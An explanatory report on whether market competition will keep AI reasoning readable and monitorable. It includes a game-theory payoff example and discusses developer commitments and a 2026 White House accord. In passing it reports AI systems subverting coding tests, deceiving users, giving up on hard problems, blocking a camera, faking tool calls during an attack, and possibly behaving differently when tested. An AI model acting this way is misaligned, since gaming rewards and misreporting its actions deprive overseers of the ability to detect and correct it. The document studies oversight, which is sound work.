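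With 100,000 tries, the result reverses. The wider search is almost certain to find a brilliant strategy, and the restricted search never will, because none of the thousand legible strategies is brilliant. This is a small example of Sutton's lesson that restrictions which help when computing is scarce become a handicap when it is plentiful.

Pretraining on human writing starts a model among strategies that people can follow, and reinforcement learning moves it from there, so real training is not a random search. Coconut could not learn to reason in vectors without first learning from written steps. The history of reasoning models also counts against a simple version of the argument. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak recalled that ten years earlier researchers had expected to build agents from networks that reasoned in high-dimensional vectors. Developers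 ended up with models that reason in language, which Korbak described as luck. Astral Codex Ten calls the chain of thought "purely a capabilities play" that happened to make models easier to oversee.

Competition has so far favoured readable reasoning. The counterargument is that this happened because developers could train models to reason in text and had no good way to train them to reason in anything else. If developers learn how to train long latent reasoning, competition could favour that instead. Ouro and its successors are early, small-scale attempts, and their results do not settle how much the method can achieve.

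### Better by whose measure

The argument works only if a strategy with a higher reward is a better one. In practice, developers reward a proxy, something they can measure that usually goes along with what they want. For example, a company might train a customer-service agent and reward it for every case it closes. The best legible strategy might close 80 cases out of 100 and leave 75 customers satisfied. An unrestricted search might find a strategy that closes 98 by marking difficult cases as resolved, and leaves 60 customers satisfied. The inequality holds, because the second strategy earns more reward, but it leaves 15 fewer customers satisfied.

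This happens in real training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which announced the work by Baker and colleagues, lists models that subverted the tests in coding tasks, deceived users, or gave up when a problem was too hard. The agent in the MONA experiments that learned to block the camera is another example.

Christiano's argument has the same problem. To show how much inaccessible information matters, he imagined a company run entirely by experiments on easily measured quantities. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, including the quality of its code, its customers' goodwill and its ability to hire. He meant this as a warning to people who can supervise AI only through such measures, but it applies equally to a developer who lets a system optimise those measures without understanding how.

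A defender of the argument can answer that the company would soon notice its customers were unhappy and fix the reward, and that the unrestricted system would then lead on the corrected measure too. Legible systems can also exploit their rewards. Hubinger pointed out that a model trained to win approval might produce ideas that sound convincing but are useless. If those ideas take years to fail, the model will look more competitive than it is until then.

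Both kinds of system can therefore deceive the people who measure them, and how quickly faults are found matters more than legibility in itself. Competition removes opaque systems whose faults show up within a sales cycle, but it does much less about faults that emerge slowly or harm people who are not customers. Readable reasoning is most valuable in those cases because it can reveal a fault before the results do. The market also gives developers the least reason to pay for it in those cases.

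### Who would pay for readable reasoning

Hubinger suggested that buyers might pay a premium for having a person make decisions, perhaps because people find it easier to negotiate with one another. He also noted that keeping a person in the loop adds little expense when a business needs only a few high-quality decisions. He offered both as possibilities, without data on what anyone would pay. There is a little evidence from DeepSeek, which accepted a slight loss of performance in R1 because people preferred the more readable output.

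Buyers usually want to check the finished work. A law firm needs a memo whose citations it can verify, and an engineer needs a calculation that another engineer can follow. A developer can meet that demand with an opaque system that finds the answer and a second model that explains it, as in Kim and Lee's experiment. OpenAI has sold reasoning models since 2024 while hiding their chains of thought from customers, so its customers cannot have been paying to read them. Demand for checkable work may therefore keep answers legible without giving developers a reason to keep the reasoning monitorable.

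Developers have their own reasons to want readable reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues write that it helps researchers notice faulty tests, such as those where a model has memorised the questions, fails because of a bug in the testing software, or detects that it is being tested. A developer who misses such faults will misjudge how good its model is. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitoring to catch models exploiting their rewards. Pachocki writes that this monitoring became an extremely important way to study how the company's models behave in situations unlike their training.

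Readable reasoning also helps people investigate when something has gone wrong, as with the attack on Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the outside investigation, said the agents had faked some of their tool calls, the records of what they did with other software. He argued that agents able to reason at length without text could have faked tool calls to build an elaborate false account of events.

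These are good reasons for a developer to keep some readable reasoning, but they do not ensure that it will keep enough. The company that releases a faster or cheaper model receives the extra revenue. But if the model attacks another company's computers, the victim bears much of the damage, and regulators and customers may become warier of every developer. A rational company would count only its own share of that harm. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the commercial pressure to adopt them will always exist.

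Pachocki describes such pressure from inside OpenAI, a leading developer. He writes that the company directs its research towards AI systems that improve themselves because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He adds that greatly accelerating this research may not be the right choice for researchers collectively. A simple model of competition shows how a company can hold both views without contradiction.

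### A worked example with two developers

*Information Hazards in AI Races* describes a trade-off in which effort put into performance raises an actor's chance of winning a race, while effort put into safety lowers the risk of disaster. Suppose two developers, A and B, face a version of this trade-off, where each can build either a system whose reasoning people can read or an opaque one that performs better. The numbers in this example are invented.

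If two competing developers both build readable systems, each earns 10. A developer that switches to an opaque system while its rival stays readable takes 4 in sales from its rival. If both switch, neither takes sales from the other. Every opaque system also creates a risk of accidents, which costs each developer 2 on average, whichever of them built it, and costs the public 5.

If A switches alone, it earns 10 + 4 − 2 = 12, and B earns 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. If both switch, each earns 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. The table shows these payoffs and three variations on them, with A's earnings first.

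| Conditions | Both readable | A opaque, B readable | Both opaque | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for readability | 10, 10 | 12, 4 | 6, 6 | Both switch |
| Readability is worth 3 to any developer that keeps it | 13, 13 | 12, 7 | 6, 6 | Neither switches |
| Readability is worth 3, but only while both keep it | 13, 13 | 12, 4 | 6, 6 | Depends on what each expects |
| Opaque systems incur a penalty of 3 | 10, 10 | 9, 4 | 3, 3 | Neither switches |

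The first case is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns more by switching, whatever the other does. If B is readable, A can raise its earnings from 10 to 12, and if B is opaque, A can raise them from 4 to 6. Both therefore switch and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had switched.

Switching gains a developer 4 in sales, or prevents the loss of 4, and adds 2 to its own costs, for a net gain of 2. A developer will stay legible without outside intervention when legibility is worth more than 2 to it, whether because customers pay for checkable work or because engineers fix faults faster. In the second case it is worth 3, so neither developer switches. The developers would make the same choices if the harm to the public were 50 instead of 5, because that harm doesn't affect their payoffs.

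The third case could arise if readable reasoning is worth keeping only because the industry shares tests, monitoring tools and auditors that depend on it. A developer should then keep its models' reasoning readable if it expects its rival to do the same, and switch to opaque reasoning if it doesn't. A rumour that the rival has switched can be enough to start a race. In September 2026, Pachocki responded to the report about Astra's recurrent depth by saying he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability "kicked off by confused reporting".

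A legal penalty changes the outcome in the first case if its expected cost is more than 2. A fine of 3 is enough when regulators detect every violation. If they detect only half, the expected fine is 1.5 and both developers switch. At that detection rate, the fine would have to exceed 4.

The developers might also solve the first case by agreement. Suppose they face the same choice every year and agree to stay readable, with the threat that if one breaks the agreement, the other will switch permanently. A developer that cheats earns 12 for one year and 6 a year afterwards, instead of a steady 10. If it values each year's earnings at δ times those of the year before, keeping the agreement pays when

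10 ≥ 12(1 − δ) + 6δ,

which means that δ is at least 1/3. Most companies would satisfy that condition. If the rival takes two years to discover the cheating, however, δ has to be at least 0.58. Secrecy therefore weakens an agreement, and architectures are easy to keep secret. The public learned of Astra's from a leak. An agreement would also fail if one year's lead were enough to win the market for good, since the threat of later competition would then mean nothing.

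Some situations need law even when the developers trust each other. Suppose opaque systems also attract new customers, worth 5 to each developer that builds one. Each developer then earns 11 if both switch and 10 if neither does, so they have no reason to agree not to switch. The public loses 10 if they both switch, which brings the total for developers and public down from 20 to 12, but the public has no part in the negotiation.

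The model leaves out much, including smaller rivals, foreign competitors and the possibility that an opaque system performs no better. Its most important input is the size of the capability gain, but nobody has published a measurement of that gain for a frontier model. It also treats the value of readability as fixed, although developers' reliance on monitoring has changed quickly.

### What developers have agreed to

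The joint paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, published in July 2025, has more than 40 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It represents their own views and does not bind their employers. They recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, a developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. One that chose an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might explain the decision in the system card.

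Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called latent-reasoning designs, including Coconut and Geiping's looped model, a threat to monitorability but did not propose banning them. They thought developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They also warned that firmly committing to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out better safety methods, such as some kinds of process supervision.

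Developers have followed the first two recommendations to some extent. OpenAI published its evaluations in December 2025 and released part of the test suite the following April. Korbak said in his talk that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability. It is harder to tell from outside whether developers have followed the third. OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability and released the model anyway. In the system card, the company said it would not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not give the limit. Rivals therefore cannot match it, and outsiders cannot tell when a company has crossed it.

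Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. If so, the benefits of readability to a developer might make up for the lost capability, and its private value in the example could rise above 2. But this depends on the developer holding back when monitoring fails, and a less careful rival might carry on. Pachocki also wants governments or other bodies to make safety thresholds mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. He hopes voluntary slowdowns become common in the meantime.

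Several researchers asked for a more specific agreement after the news about Astra. Korbak, then at OpenAI, wanted the leading companies to commit never to train a frontier-scale model that was recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable, though he did not think Astra was such a model. His colleague Jasmine Wang called for several companies to commit to avoiding neuralese. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard, and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

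Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, argued that all developers should want shared bounds on monitorability, because nobody benefits from very capable models that can do serious harm undetected. A bound on monitorability test results would cover reasoning hidden in additional ordinary layers, which a ban on recurrence would not, but a model might recognise the tests and behave differently during them. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, wanted legislation to give independent experts access to companies' architectural decisions, so that the public would not have to judge those decisions from leaks and arguments on social media.

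Joshua Achiam of OpenAI considered readable reasoning too fragile to be a principle of long-term safety and expected any strategy built on it to fail eventually. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, predicted that within a year monitors that read a network's internal activity would be at least as good as those that read its chain of thought. Greenblatt doubted this and suggested that such monitors might catch up only because chains of thought had become nearly worthless. If roon is right, a legibility requirement could become unnecessary, and a limit on opaque architectures would give up capability for little benefit. But dropping the requirement now would mean relying on monitors that nobody has yet shown to work.

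### The White House accord and antitrust law

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, under the accord each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to oversee this, hire an outside assessor and have a board committee receive the reports. A company could do all four without keeping its models' reasoning readable.

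Nothing in the accord compels the companies to act or alters their commercial incentives, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out. The signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) is more positive and considers the accord a step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

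The accord's firmest promise, that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety, may also be the most relevant to legibility. An agreement to limit opaque architectures would need such meetings, but it could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the US government would need to issue a narrow waiver before companies could coordinate on the pace of development. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. An agreement to give up some performance for readable reasoning would be open to the same charge. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the promise of regular meetings might work as the waiver Amodei wanted, but no court has tested this.

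An industry body could set a common standard instead. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relays a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Hassabis wrote about testing what models can do, but such a body could also test monitorability, and publishing the scores would help each developer see whether the others were keeping an agreement.

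Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House later announced dates for the accord. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those controls are to monitor models' alignment and ensure that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the reported terms mentions chains of thought or limits how much reasoning a model may do outside them.
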